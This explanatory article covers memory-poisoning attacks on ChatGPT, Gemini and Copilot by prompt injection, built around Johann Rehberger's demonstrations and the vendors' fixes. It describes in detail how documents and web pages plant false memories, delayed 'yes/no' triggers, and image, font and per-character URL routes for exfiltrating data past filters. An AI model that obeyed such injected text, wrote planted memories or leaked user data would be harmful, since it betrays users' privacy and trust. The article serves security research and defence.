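# Memory poisoning of AI assistants through prompt injection: Johann Rehberger's findings and the dispute over them

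## How an assistant's memory works and how outside text can reach it

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI assistants that have persistent memory, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. These assistants store information about a user and bring it into later, separate conversations. An attacker tries to get false facts or instructions into that store, for instance by hiding text in a web page or document that the user then asks the assistant to read. The security researcher Johann Rehberger began demonstrating such attacks on ChatGPT in 2024 and has shown similar ones on Gemini and Copilot. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's own blog, OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because an outsider could alter what was stored about a user and so affect every later conversation.

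### One stream of text

A large language model, the program behind such an assistant, takes in a sequence of text and produces a continuation. Before each reply, the app assembles that sequence from the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, and any outside material the request calls for, such as the text of a web page. Developers put markers between these parts and train models to give the developer's and the user's words more weight than the rest, but that weighting is only a learned tendency. The model has no equivalent of the strict separation a database can keep between a command and the customer's name it looks up, so a sentence from a web page can end up working as an instruction.

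This makes indirect prompt injection possible. Untrusted content, meaning text or images the user did not create, can contain hidden instructions that the model follows as if its user had given them, so the attacker does not need access to the user's account. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a shared document in which one line, perhaps in white type on a white page, contains an instruction to do something else as well.

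How much damage this does depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write text, the result may be a misleading summary. Most assistants also have tools, which are functions the model calls by writing a request in a set format. The surrounding software then carries out the request. These tools include web search and, since 2024, saving a memory.

### Writing, retrieval and use

Suppose a user mentions to an assistant that she is vegetarian, and the system saves a short note saying so. Weeks later she opens a new chat and asks for dinner ideas. The system retrieves the note and adds it to the text the model receives with her question, and the model suggests recipes without meat. The memory is ordinary text at every stage, and it reaches the model in the same input as everything else.

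Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give these steps a compact notation. The user's input U consists of a query q and any attached material d. M is the store of memories, W the mechanism that writes them, R the mechanism that retrieves them and G the model that generates the reply. After a conversation the store becomes

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M),

and in a later conversation, with a new input U′, the reply is

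y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The problem arises in the first line because W works on all of U, including d, which a stranger may have written. The second line no longer includes d, but M′ still contains whatever W took from d.

ChatGPT's original design is a simple example. Soon after the launch, Rehberger asked ChatGPT for its system prompt and found two additions. The first, near the beginning, was a memory tool named "bio", which the model called to add, change or delete memories. The second, at the end, was a section headed "Model Set Context", which listed the stored memories with their dates. The app supplied this list again in each new chat. Users didn't need a special command to save a memory; they could just ask ChatGPT to remember that they liked cookies, for example. The app then showed a "Memory updated" notice, which they could click to see what had changed. The feature was on by default.

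A model that reads outside text and can save memories has to distinguish a user's request to remember something from a similar instruction in a document, using only the text. Rehberger's attacks exploited models' confusion between the two. When a model resisted a direct instruction, he could sometimes succeed with delayed tool invocation, which plants an instruction for the model to follow only when the user later says or does something ordinary.

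In other systems, such as Mem0, which developers can add to their own assistants, a separate program reads the conversation and extracts whatever seems worth keeping. When the model itself saves a memory through a tool call, that call is a distinct event that the app can announce, block or hold until the user confirms it. An extractor may run later, in the background, and Pulipaka and colleagues point out that by then it is too late to intervene on the fly, because the system has already taken in the hostile content. It also seems possible for an assistant to ignore a planted line in its reply while the extractor still records it.

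Systems also differ in how they retrieve memories. Some supply every memory each time, as ChatGPT did in 2024. This is easy while the list is short, and it guarantees that a planted note appears in every new chat. Many systems instead fetch only the notes most similar to the user's question. They convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. They then rank the notes by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two directions agree. A false note about shopping may therefore go unused until the user asks about something to buy. But an attacker can guess likely questions and word the note to resemble them, without seeing the user's other memories.

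A system can also leave the selection to a model, as Google's newer design for Gemini partly does. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a design in which the model itself searches the user's data, and a step called "context packing" identifies and condenses the relevant pieces. Some selection is unavoidable because a user's emails and photos alone often exceed what the model can take in at once by orders of magnitude. If a user asks for restaurants near a hotel, Gemini might search recent emails for the trip and then look for past restaurant bookings. This makes retrieval harder for an attacker to predict, but the model can read a planted note just as easily once the system has selected it.

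### What the products do in late 2026

ChatGPT no longer relies mainly on the simple list of memories it used in 2024. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that these saved memories, written only during a conversation and usually in response to a strong cue, tended to go stale. In April 2025 the company added a background process, called "dreaming", that reads the chat history and builds a picture of the user. A new version in June 2026 made this process the foundation of ChatGPT's memory. It also updates notes as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one.

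Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Claude's older memory summarized conversations in the background and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that Claude now saves individual topics during the chat. Cowork, Anthropic's product for handing Claude longer tasks, uses the same memory when those tasks run in the cloud. Both ways of writing memories are therefore in wide use, and a defence that suits one may offer little protection for the other.

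The range of material that feeds memory is probably a bigger change for security. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, depending on plan and region. Ellis (2026) notes in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* that Gemini also draws on connected apps as well as chats. Much of what is in an inbox is written by other people. Venkatachary gives an example of how such text could create a false assumption about the user without any attacker. Gemini might infer from a ticket receipt in the user's email that the user loves heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. Google reports that it has worked to make this system more resistant to prompt injection.

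Memories can now also move between assistants. Since March 2026, Gemini users have been able to paste in a summary of what another assistant has stored about them (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). That summary would presumably include any planted notes.

Default memory settings differ by product and account type. Gemini's memory is on by default and its connections to other Google apps are off, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains the effect of deleting a chat, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* gives the rules for Claude. The Copilot details here concern work accounts, for which Microsoft publishes instructions for users and separate answers for administrators.

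| Assistant | Default | Effect of switching memory off | Effect of deleting the original chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On in 2024; OpenAI's current help page gives no general default for personal accounts | Past chats remain, and memory can draw on them again if the user turns it back on; a separate option also deletes the remembered summary | Saved memories remain |
| Gemini | On in the UK launch; connected apps off | Past chats remain; a full clear-out also means deleting them and turning off activity storage | Gemini stops personalizing from that chat |
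| Claude | On for Free, Pro and Max; off for Team and Enterprise | "Pause" keeps memories unused; "reset" deletes them for good | Memories remain |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | On, unless an administrator turns it off | Copilot stops applying saved memories but keeps them | Saved memories remain |

The last column matters most after an attack. In three of the four products, deleting the conversation does not remove memories planted through a suspicious document. Deleting one conversation may not be enough in Gemini either, because a fact may have more than one source. Google advises users to delete every chat that contains the fact and to disconnect the app it came from.

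Finding a planted note is easier in some products than in others. Anthropic lists everything Claude remembers by topic. Google began rolling out a comparable page for Gemini in November 2026, and Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found that it includes a history of changes. When Ellis used the page to remove the fact that she had two cats, Gemini could no longer give the number but remembered that she had changed something about cats. ChatGPT's summary is only a high-level view, and OpenAI warns that it may omit details. A summary that shows no planted note is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than a list without one was in 2024. Users can still switch back to the older list where that option is available. On work accounts, Copilot shows a "Memory updated" notice when a user tells it to remember something, but Microsoft's audit log doesn't record memory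 actions, so a company investigating an incident could search for the memory itself but not for a log entry showing when it was added.

All of this applies to ordinary chats. ChatGPT's temporary chats and Claude's incognito chats do not create memories, so they are a sensible place to open a document from a doubtful source.

### How a picture can carry data out

Some attackers want to steal a user's private data as well as influence the assistant. Exfiltration means sending that data to a server the attacker controls. An assistant can do this without an email tool, since loading an image can be enough.

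Chat apps display replies as formatted text, which can include an image by giving its web address. Many apps have fetched these images without waiting for a click. The part of a web address after the server's name can contain almost any text, and the server receives that text with the request. Websites routinely use this to pass along information such as a search term.

An injected instruction can therefore make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server, with the user's private words encoded at the end. When the app requests the image, the server logs the request, and the attacker reads the data from the log. The server can return a single transparent pixel or nothing, since the request already contained the data.

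In this scheme, the model writes the image's address and the app fetches the image. An app that refuses to load images from unfamiliar servers blocks this route even when the model still follows the injected instruction. This fix doesn't stop the instruction from reaching the model, and if the instruction came from a poisoned memory, that memory remains.

### Injections that end and injections that stay

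Without persistent memory, an injection works only in the conversation that contains the hostile document. When the user starts a new conversation, the app gives the model a new input without that document, so the attacker has to lure the user again.

Once the injection has produced a stored memory, the document is no longer needed. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a "one-to-many" effect, in which a single exposure can influence many later conversations. Their examples range from a false note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink to one that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. Text from a stranger's web page also loses its origin and comes back as a fact about the user. In ChatGPT's 2024 design, it came back inside the system prompt, alongside OpenAI's own instructions. Rehberger combined this persistence with exfiltration in an attack he named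 SpAIware. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* reported that a planted memory kept sending the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker from every new chat.

A stored injection has more ways to fail than an immediate one. The system has to write the memory, retrieve it in a relevant conversation and then act on it, and Pulipaka and colleagues count an attack as successful only if all three happen. If each step worked half the time, given success at the one before, one attempt in eight would succeed in a single later conversation. But once the memory is stored, the system has another chance to retrieve it and act on it in each new chat until someone deletes it.

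## Rehberger's case: planted memories in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot

Johann Rehberger has more than twenty years' experience testing computer systems by attacking them. He built teams to do this at Microsoft and Uber. His *Speaker Profile* from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, lists him as Red Team Director at the games company Electronic Arts.

Others had foreseen attacks on memory before ChatGPT had a memory feature. In slides for a 2023 talk at the security conference Black Hat, Kai Greshake named "infecting the memory" as a way for an injection to persist, and described controlling an assistant remotely through instructions fetched from a server. Rehberger's contribution was to make these ideas work on products people were already using.

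### Three routes into ChatGPT

Rehberger's simplest test, in May 2024, used a Google Drive document, which ChatGPT had just become able to open. The document contained a bulleted list of false facts and an instruction to remember them. When Rehberger referred to it in a chat, ChatGPT read it and used its memory tool to save each bullet point as a separate memory. It then used these memories in a new conversation. Rehberger also uploaded an image and asked ChatGPT to analyze it, and instructions in the image led the model to save a memory he had not asked for.

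Planting memories through web pages was harder. ChatGPT fetched the page from Rehberger's server but did not call the memory tool, although injection through browsing had once been easy. He first suspected a fixed rule that switched tools off once a web page had entered the chat, but some wordings worked, which such a rule would have prevented. When the page asked for a picture as well as a memory, ChatGPT created both on at least two or three occasions. Delayed tool invocation also succeeded a few times, though Embrace The Red calls it "flaky". Rehberger concluded that the defence probably lay in the model's behaviour, or in a second model that checked for instructions. Either would make the attack less likely to succeed without ruling it out.

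He soon found more dependable wordings. Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* describes web pages that added or erased memories, and puts their reliability at "close to 100%", but gives no count of attempts. One page sometimes failed when the user already had memories, so he wrote another that worked better in that case. An attack that works on a nearly empty test account may therefore fail more often on an account in daily use.

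A single injection could write dozens of false memories or delete everything ChatGPT had stored. An injection could also use stored memories without changing them. One of Rehberger's web pages made ChatGPT draw a picture based on its memories of the user.

Rehberger then showed that one planted memory could disable the assistant. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, the user visits a web page with ChatGPT, and the model saves a note that the user likes to have every question answered with a maintenance notice. ChatGPT then answers everything with that notice, in every chat, until the user finds and deletes the memory. The note is worded as a personal preference, which the memory feature is meant to save, so a filter that looked only for obvious commands might well let it through.

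### SpAIware: a memory that sends data out

These planted memories could mislead the user or make ChatGPT useless, but they sent nothing back to the attacker. SpAIware, the attack on ChatGPT's macOS app that Rehberger published in September 2024, did send data back.

The user asked ChatGPT to open a web page or analyze a document from an untrusted source. Text in the page or document led the model to save a memory containing an instruction to add an image to every reply and put the conversation's text in the image's address. Each time ChatGPT answered, the request for the image sent Rehberger's server the user's words and ChatGPT's reply. The image could be invisible, so the answer looked normal. The leak continued in new, unrelated chats.

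Rehberger had already reported both weaknesses, the image leak in April 2023 and the planted memories in May 2024. OpenAI's later check on image addresses did not cover the macOS app. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* argues that the memory feature made the older leak much more dangerous. An image leak on its own exposes one conversation, which may contain little more than a request to summarize a web page, while a false memory lasts much longer but sends nothing out. When the two are combined, a single visit exposes whatever the user types afterwards, perhaps weeks later, so the attacker no longer has to reach the user when the chat contains something valuable.

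The attack still needed both the planted memory and the image route. OpenAI stopped it by closing the image route in the app, but web pages could still plant memories. The attack also depended on wording that could stop working. Rehberger's original web page failed sometime in July 2024, and he had to work around the change before he could record his demonstration.

He added that the method could "technically" be used to set up a command and control channel. The term comes from ordinary malware, where infected computers regularly contact a server for new instructions. SpAIware's planted memory gave the assistant one fixed task, whereas a memory used for command and control would make it repeatedly fetch a particular web page and follow the instructions there. The attacker could then change the task by editing the page, without having to lure the user again.

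Rehberger had built a working version by the end of 2024 and presented it at Black Hat Europe. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* documents the demonstration, in which the user opened a page on the code-sharing site GitHub with ChatGPT, and the page planted the memory. ChatGPT then collected new instructions whenever the user started a conversation or said hello. Rehberger had planned for it to do so once a day but sped it up for the audience. One instruction changed the user's name in memory. Another had ChatGPT draw a picture from its stored memories, and the picture reflected false details planted by earlier instructions, including an age of 102. Rehberger also found new ways past OpenAI's address check, so the channel could also send data out.

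### Gemini and the delayed trigger

Google had anticipated part of the problem, and Gemini generally did not call sensitive tools while processing untrusted content. Rehberger had found this safeguard in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard. A hostile image could make Bard look up flights, hotels and YouTube videos, but Bard did not call the tool that opened the user's emails and documents.

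Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* explains that the block applied only to the turn (one user message and the reply to it) in which the untrusted text arrived. An injected instruction could therefore take effect in the next turn. In Rehberger's test, an email contained an instruction to find a document about cats in the user's Drive when the user made another request. The user asked Gemini to retrieve the email and then asked something else, and Gemini opened the document and printed its contents.

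At that stage the trick could pull private text into a chat, but Rehberger knew of no open route for sending it out. It became more useful to an attacker once Gemini had a memory to write to. The memory attack became public in February 2025, when OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) recorded it in a database of AI incidents. Rehberger used Gemini Advanced, the paid version, and the steps were as follows:

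1. The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. The text is harmless apart from some instructions at the beginning.
2. Gemini writes the summary and, following those instructions, adds two things to it. One is a sentence with a condition: if the user answers "yes", "sure" or "no", save certain facts to memory. The other is a friendly offer to tell the user more about Einstein. Gemini has not called the memory tool, so the safeguard has nothing to block.
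3. The user accepts the offer by typing "yes".
4. Gemini now has a new message from its user and, higher up in the same conversation, a sentence that ties this message to saving a memory. It calls the tool as if the user had asked it to.

Gemini stored a false nickname, an age of 102, a fondness for ice cream and cookies, and a belief that the earth is flat. Rehberger then asked how old he was, to show that Gemini would use the false age.

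Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* attributes the failure to the model treating the planted request as the user's own. By the time the tool ran, the hostile instruction was part of Gemini's earlier reply, and the newest text came from the user, so a rule applied only to the current turn would miss the attack. The user's "yes" was also a poor sign of consent, since it answered a question about Einstein. The condition covered "no" as well, so the attacker did not need the user to accept the offer.

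An attentive user could have caught the attack at two points. The planted condition was visible in the middle of the summary, and Gemini displayed a notice with a link to the saved information when it wrote the memory. Rehberger compared the attack to phishing because it relies on someone continuing a conversation without reading closely. He thought this inattention would become easier to exploit as replies grew longer.

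### Copilot: both attacks in one document

Rehberger presented his most complete version at DEF CON Singapore, a hacker conference that ran from 28 to 30 April 2026, according to CSIT's *DEF CON comes to Singapore!*. His main target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that companies use with their email, Teams messages and shared documents. Microsoft had patched the flaws by then.

He first planted false memories. A document that the user opened with Copilot contained an instruction to record that the user was 102 years old, lived in "the Matrix" and preferred answers in Mandarin Chinese. Copilot saved this, and in later conversations it answered English questions in Mandarin. The only sign was a "Memory updated" line in small type below the user's message. An injection could also delete memories, which an attacker might do to remove useful preferences or evidence of the attack.

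Separately, he had found a new way to get data out of Copilot, which could display a small web page inside the chat. The software removed ordinary images from these pages but still let them load fonts from outside servers. A font request, like an image request, can carry data in its address. In one demonstration, the user opened a malicious shared Word document and typed only "hi there". Copilot searched the user's mailbox, found a particular email and put its contents in the address of a font. This attack did not involve memory, so it would have ended with the conversation.

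The combined attack used another document about Einstein. The user asked Copilot to summarize it and got a normal-looking answer that ended by asking whether the information had been helpful. Replying either "yes" or "no" triggered the planted instruction, and Copilot saved a memory that the user wanted passwords and codes displayed immediately in a web page preview, with a font from Rehberger's server. When the user mentioned a secret in a new conversation, Copilot created the page and opened the preview without a click, and the font request sent the secret to Rehberger. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* points out that this would have continued in every later conversation until someone removed the memory.

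Rehberger used the delay in Copilot mainly to get past safeguards that made a direct instruction less reliable, whereas in Gemini, waiting for the next message got round a block tied to the turn. Unlike the memory planted in ChatGPT, which copied everything, the one in Copilot stayed inactive until the user handled a password or code, so the user would have had fewer chances to notice anything odd.

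The consumer version of Copilot had similar flaws. An uploaded file could write false facts to its memory. In Microsoft's Edge browser, an injection could make Copilot send an attacker all its stored facts about the user by opening a web address that contained them. Rehberger did not claim to have combined the two attacks in the consumer product, because he was unsure whether both flaws had ever been exploitable at the same time.

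### The argument for treating memory as a security matter

In *Trust No AI*, Rehberger (2024) judges prompt injection by the three properties that information security traditionally protects: confidentiality, integrity and availability. His memory attacks on ChatGPT damaged all three. SpAIware exposed private conversations, false memories corrupted the stored record, and the maintenance notice made the assistant unusable. He therefore rejected OpenAI's label of "model safety issue".

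Rehberger's case is strongest when it does not depend on any single bug. No method is certain to stop every prompt injection. Training can make a model resist more often, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. If the model can also write to memory without asking the user, some outside text will eventually be saved there, and the harm from it will not end on its own.

Persistent memory can also defeat attempts to prevent data theft by keeping private data and untrusted content in separate conversations. Rehberger uses the "lethal trifecta", programmer Simon Willison's term for an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. A cautious user might never open a stranger's document in a chat that contains passwords. The Copilot attack showed that this precaution can fail. The hostile document was in one conversation and the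 secret in another, and the stored note connected them.

Rehberger accepts automatic saving of memories when the user's own message clearly asks for it. Otherwise, he would have the assistant suggest a memory and wait for approval. He also warns that as models improve and attacks fail more often, users may become careless and rely on the model to enforce a boundary it cannot guarantee.

Rehberger shows that planted memories are possible and that their effects can last. The practical risk also depends on how often the attacks succeed outside demonstrations, so someone could accept most of his argument and still think the risk is small.

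### Staged attacks without success rates

Rehberger's evidence on how often these attacks would succeed in practice is thin. He wrote the hostile documents, opened them himself and supplied the "yes" that set off the delayed attacks. He published no success rates, only descriptions ranging from "at least 2-3 times" to "close to 100%", without saying how many attempts either was based on. His videos of successful attacks don't show how many tries came before them. This is normal for security research, where one working example is enough to show that a flaw exists, but a company can't use it to estimate whether one in two hostile documents would succeed or one in two hundred.

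Every attack also depends on the user bringing the hostile content to the assistant by opening a page, uploading a file or asking about a shared document. The delayed attacks work only if the user then sends a suitable reply, so they fail if the user reads the summary and closes the chat. These actions are ordinary, but each requirement reduces the number of people an attacker would reach.

Microsoft's assessment of the Copilot flaw reflects some of this. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives the severity as 5.3 out of 10, with high attack complexity and user interaction required. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 21 March 2026. But the score is a poor guide to the danger of planted memories, because it rates the loss of confidentiality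 as high and the effect on integrity as nil, and so appears to measure only the data leak.

Other researchers have found similar flaws. In *HackedGPT*, the security company Tenable reported seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including persistence and the theft of users' memories. Some were present with GPT-5. Nelson's *ChatGPT's memory feature supercharges prompt injection* reports that researchers at another company, Radware, built an attack chain called ZombieAgent that also used ChatGPT's memory to persist. These findings make it unlikely that Rehberger's results came from a peculiarity of his set-up, though they too are researchers' demonstrations.

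The attacks can also stop working quickly. When Rehberger retried the Edge attack on consumer Copilot a few weeks before his talk in Singapore, Copilot consistently blocked the document he uploaded.

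## How OpenAI, Google and Microsoft answered, and what they fixed

All three companies closed routes that injected instructions could use to send out private data. They were less consistent about planted memories, because each had to decide whether it is a security flaw for an outsider to write to a user's memory, even if no data is stolen. OpenAI and Google put such writes in a lesser category. Microsoft fixed the flaw that allowed them, but its public record of that flaw describes only a data leak.

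### OpenAI's check on image addresses

OpenAI took eight months to act on the image leak that Rehberger reported in April 2023. Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat but had largely stopped outside images from loading there by May.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes OpenAI's fix, a check called url_safe. Before showing an image, the ChatGPT web app sent the image's address to OpenAI's server, which classified it as safe or unsafe. If the address was classified as unsafe, the app didn't request the image, so the attacker's server received nothing.

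OpenAI's server decided whether an image was safe to load, but each app had to request that check. An app that didn't request it loaded the image unchecked. The iPhone app lacked this step in December 2023, and Rehberger warned that OpenAI would have to fix every app separately. The macOS and Android apps came out the following year with the same gap, which is why SpAIware worked on a Mac. Rehberger had suggested running the whole check on the server, where one fix would protect every app.

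Even the web version let a little data through. Rehberger tried 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. That was enough to send "hi" to his server, one image at a time. Later attackers improved on this trick.

In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outside text could plant memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue. In June, he sent a demonstration in which the planted memory also leaked the user's chats, and OpenAI fixed the leak in September with version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app. This account comes from Rehberger's timeline on Embrace The Red. He wrote that he would have liked to understand why OpenAI closed the first report.

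The fix could not have stopped the memory write. When the model calls the memory tool, the note goes into OpenAI's own storage, so there is no outside address for url_safe to check.

OpenAI has since launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays researchers for finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine dates the launch to 26 March 2026. OpenAI accepts reports there of outside text that reliably hijacks a user's agent, even when the problem doesn't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability, so a researcher could now be paid for reporting a reliable memory attack.

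### Google's "abuse risk"

Rehberger reported the Gemini memory attack in December 2024, more than a year after he reported the delayed tool invocation technique. According to Embrace The Red, Google assessed the attack as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it.

Google publicly defended the rating. In a statement quoted by Fudzilla, it called the probability low because the attack "relied on phishing or otherwise tricking the user" into summarizing a malicious document and then triggering the injected material.

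Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an "abuse risk" as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a security vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, an abuse risk is often inherent to the feature, so Google may leave the feature on and try to prevent exploitation at scale. An attack that has to trick users one at a time would naturally rank low under this definition, however much it affects each of them.

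Google treated theft from the same memory differently. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an injection that made Gemini put the user's saved information and location into a web address and open it, and Google blocked this method. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini’s long-term memory*, Google made a similar choice after Rehberger's earlier attack on Gemini. It restricted how Gemini displayed links, and once there was no known way left to send data out, it took no further steps against delayed tool invocation. Google has also described a filter that keeps Gemini from displaying any images from outside addresses.

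The company's newer bounty for AI products may now cover planted memories. According to SecurityWeek, the attacks it covers include those that modify a victim's account or data and those that lead to "persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment". A planted memory seems to fit both descriptions.

### Microsoft's fixes and its public record

Rehberger submitted five reports on Copilot over a few weeks in late 2025. Embrace The Red gives the main dates:

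- 16 October 2025: Rehberger reports the data leak through web page previews.
- 19 November: he sends Microsoft the full attack, in which a planted memory keeps leaking data.
- December: Microsoft reports that it has fixed the memory attacks, and pays a bounty.
- 5 March 2026: Microsoft closes the leak itself.

Microsoft therefore addressed the memory write first, without waiting to close the route for sending data out. Rehberger thinks the memory fix probably consists of more training against injections and more blocking of hostile content. If so, it does not guarantee that every injection will be stopped.

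Microsoft published CVE-2026-24299, an entry in the shared catalogue of software flaws, on 19 March 2026. It describes the flaw as a command injection that lets an attacker disclose information. Both the description and the severity score of 5.3 cover only the data leak. A company that relied on the entry to judge its exposure would not learn that an outsider could also have changed what Copilot stored about its staff.

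Such a company would also have trouble checking, because the audit log doesn't record memory changes. Administrators can delete users' memories but can't restrict what Copilot adds. In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature, due in September, that would keep earlier versions of memory items for investigations. An investigator could then find a planted note even after someone had deleted it.

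### The case for guarding the way out

The companies have a reasonable case for concentrating on data theft. The user has to bring the hostile text to the assistant. In Rehberger's demonstrations, the assistant showed a notice when its memory changed, and the user could open the list of memories and delete the false entry. A stolen password is harder to fix, because the user can change it but can't undo what the attacker has already done with it.

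Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025), calls it a fundamental property of current language models and sees "no way to block" these attacks "as a class". Companies can still limit the effects when a model follows hostile text. For example, ordinary software can refuse to load an unfamiliar address, whatever the text told the model to do.

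Rehberger concedes this last point. He calls the outgoing channel "the only part of this system that is realistically enforceable", and most of his praise for vendors is for their work on it.

Rehberger replied, as Embrace The Red had to OpenAI's label, that a planted memory damages the integrity of the user's stored information even if no data leaves. He made a similar point about Gemini, where a rare attack could still matter a great deal to the person it hit. Researchers at Radware, the company behind the ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT, later altered a user's stored medical history and got harmful medical advice in return, which blocking outside addresses would not have prevented.

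Rehberger seems to be right to classify memory poisoning as a security flaw. Security engineers normally count an unauthorized change to someone's records as one, even if nothing is stolen. The companies' arguments are more about how urgent the flaw is and how well anyone can fix it.

The notice and the list of memories are also weaker protection than they sound, because they help only after a memory has been saved and only if the user looks. Tenable found a display bug in ChatGPT that hid injected instructions from the user while the model could still read them, so even a careful user could have missed an attack in progress.

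### How OpenAI's fixes held

Researchers repeatedly got past OpenAI's block on sending stolen data out of ChatGPT. In October 2024, Rehberger reported that url_safe allowed some domains where an attacker could read the server's logs. One was windows.net, where anyone can set up storage on Microsoft's cloud. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows that the windows.net route still worked when Rehberger published it in August 2025. By then ChatGPT had begun to use past chats, so the attack could steal old conversations as well as new ones. Rehberger had asked OpenAI about the fix several times over the previous month and received no update.

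Tenable found another gap in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) explains that the check always accepted addresses at bing.com. Microsoft's search engine gives each result a bing.com link that forwards to the real site, so any site in Bing's index had a trusted address. An attacker can't add private text to these links, so Tenable got a separate page indexed for each letter and had ChatGPT load the pages' links in the order that spelled out the data.

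The company also found a way to write memories from a web page. ChatGPT handed browsing to a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT and which had no access to the user's memories. This separation should have protected the memories from a hostile page, but a comment under a blog post could make SearchGPT include instructions in its answer. When ChatGPT read the answer, it followed the instructions and updated its memory.

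Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* listed the flaw as unpatched and recorded six requests for an update between January and March 2025, none of which were answered. By November 2025, Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws it had found. Tenable's published demonstration of the memory attack used GPT-4o, not the newer GPT-5.

By September 2025, OpenAI had put some limits on ChatGPT's memory. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two of the limits. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service such as Gmail, it could not use memory in the same chat, so a hostile email could not save anything to memory. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory. A separate rule stopped it from adding text to any web address.

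Radware got around all three. An uploaded file could still write to memory, and ChatGPT could still open Gmail after reading its memory. The planted note made ChatGPT look up a particular email from the attacker each time the user wrote something. The email, rather than the note, contained the web addresses, with a ready-made one for every letter and digit. ChatGPT sent out private data one character at a time by opening the matching addresses.

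Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware's timeline doesn't describe the fix, so OpenAI may have blocked every step of the attack or only one.

The following month, OpenAI said in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already seen that exact address in public. An address containing a user's secret would normally be new to the crawler, so ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user. This also solves most of the problem with trusted domains, because a familiar domain is no longer enough for an address to load automatically.

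Rehberger considers the control a significant improvement. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he points out that an attacker could still get one public page indexed per letter, and suggests stopping ChatGPT from visiting the same address twice in a session. He also notes that the control only addresses exfiltration. OpenAI likewise says it doesn't promise that a page will be free of misleading or harmful instructions. The control would therefore not stop text that plants a false memory without asking for a link.

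### Gemini and the calendar invitation

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) was the best test of Google's position. The researchers hid instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and emails, which Gemini read when the user asked about upcoming events or new messages. Many of these instructions took effect only after the user said something like "thanks". Gemini then opened the windows in an apartment, turned on a boiler or started a Zoom call that filmed the user. Rehberger had reported this kind of delayed trigger more than a year earlier, but the researchers used it with tools that could do physical harm.

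Nassi and colleagues did not repeat the memory attack, because Rehberger had already shown it, but they included it in their risk ratings. Google had rated its likelihood as low because an attacker had to trick the user. Nassi and colleagues rated it "very likely" because an attacker needs only a laptop, modest skill and the victim's email address, and the user only has to do something routine. Their score measures how easy an attack is to attempt, and neither side measured how often attacks succeed.

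They still rated the overall risk of false memories as low, but that rating is only weak support for Google. Their text describes the impact as minor, which would make the risk medium on their own scale, while their summary table lists the impact as negligible. The rating also covers only disinformation, not memories that leak data or control a tool in every later chat.

Google responded much more urgently this time. It received the report on 22 February 2025, asked for 90 days and brought forward work already under way. It added wider confirmation prompts, better detection of suspicious links and a classifier to filter out injected instructions, then reran the researchers' prompts with many variations to check that the defences worked. The confirmations cover risky operations on a user's Workspace data, actions across apps and control of devices, but Google's list does not mention saving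 a memory.

### What Rehberger asked for and what the companies shipped

Rehberger made his recommendations over two years and for different products. The table compares four of his recommendations with what the companies had announced by late 2026. A company may have added a limit without announcing it.

| Recommendation | ChatGPT | Gemini | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user before saving a memory | No general prompt | Prompts for some sensitive actions; memory not listed | No general prompt; a notice appears afterwards |
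| Limit how many memories one injection can add | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Suggest memories the user has not asked for, and wait for approval | No; a background process writes them | No; Gemini learns from chats automatically | No; Copilot infers details from chats automatically |
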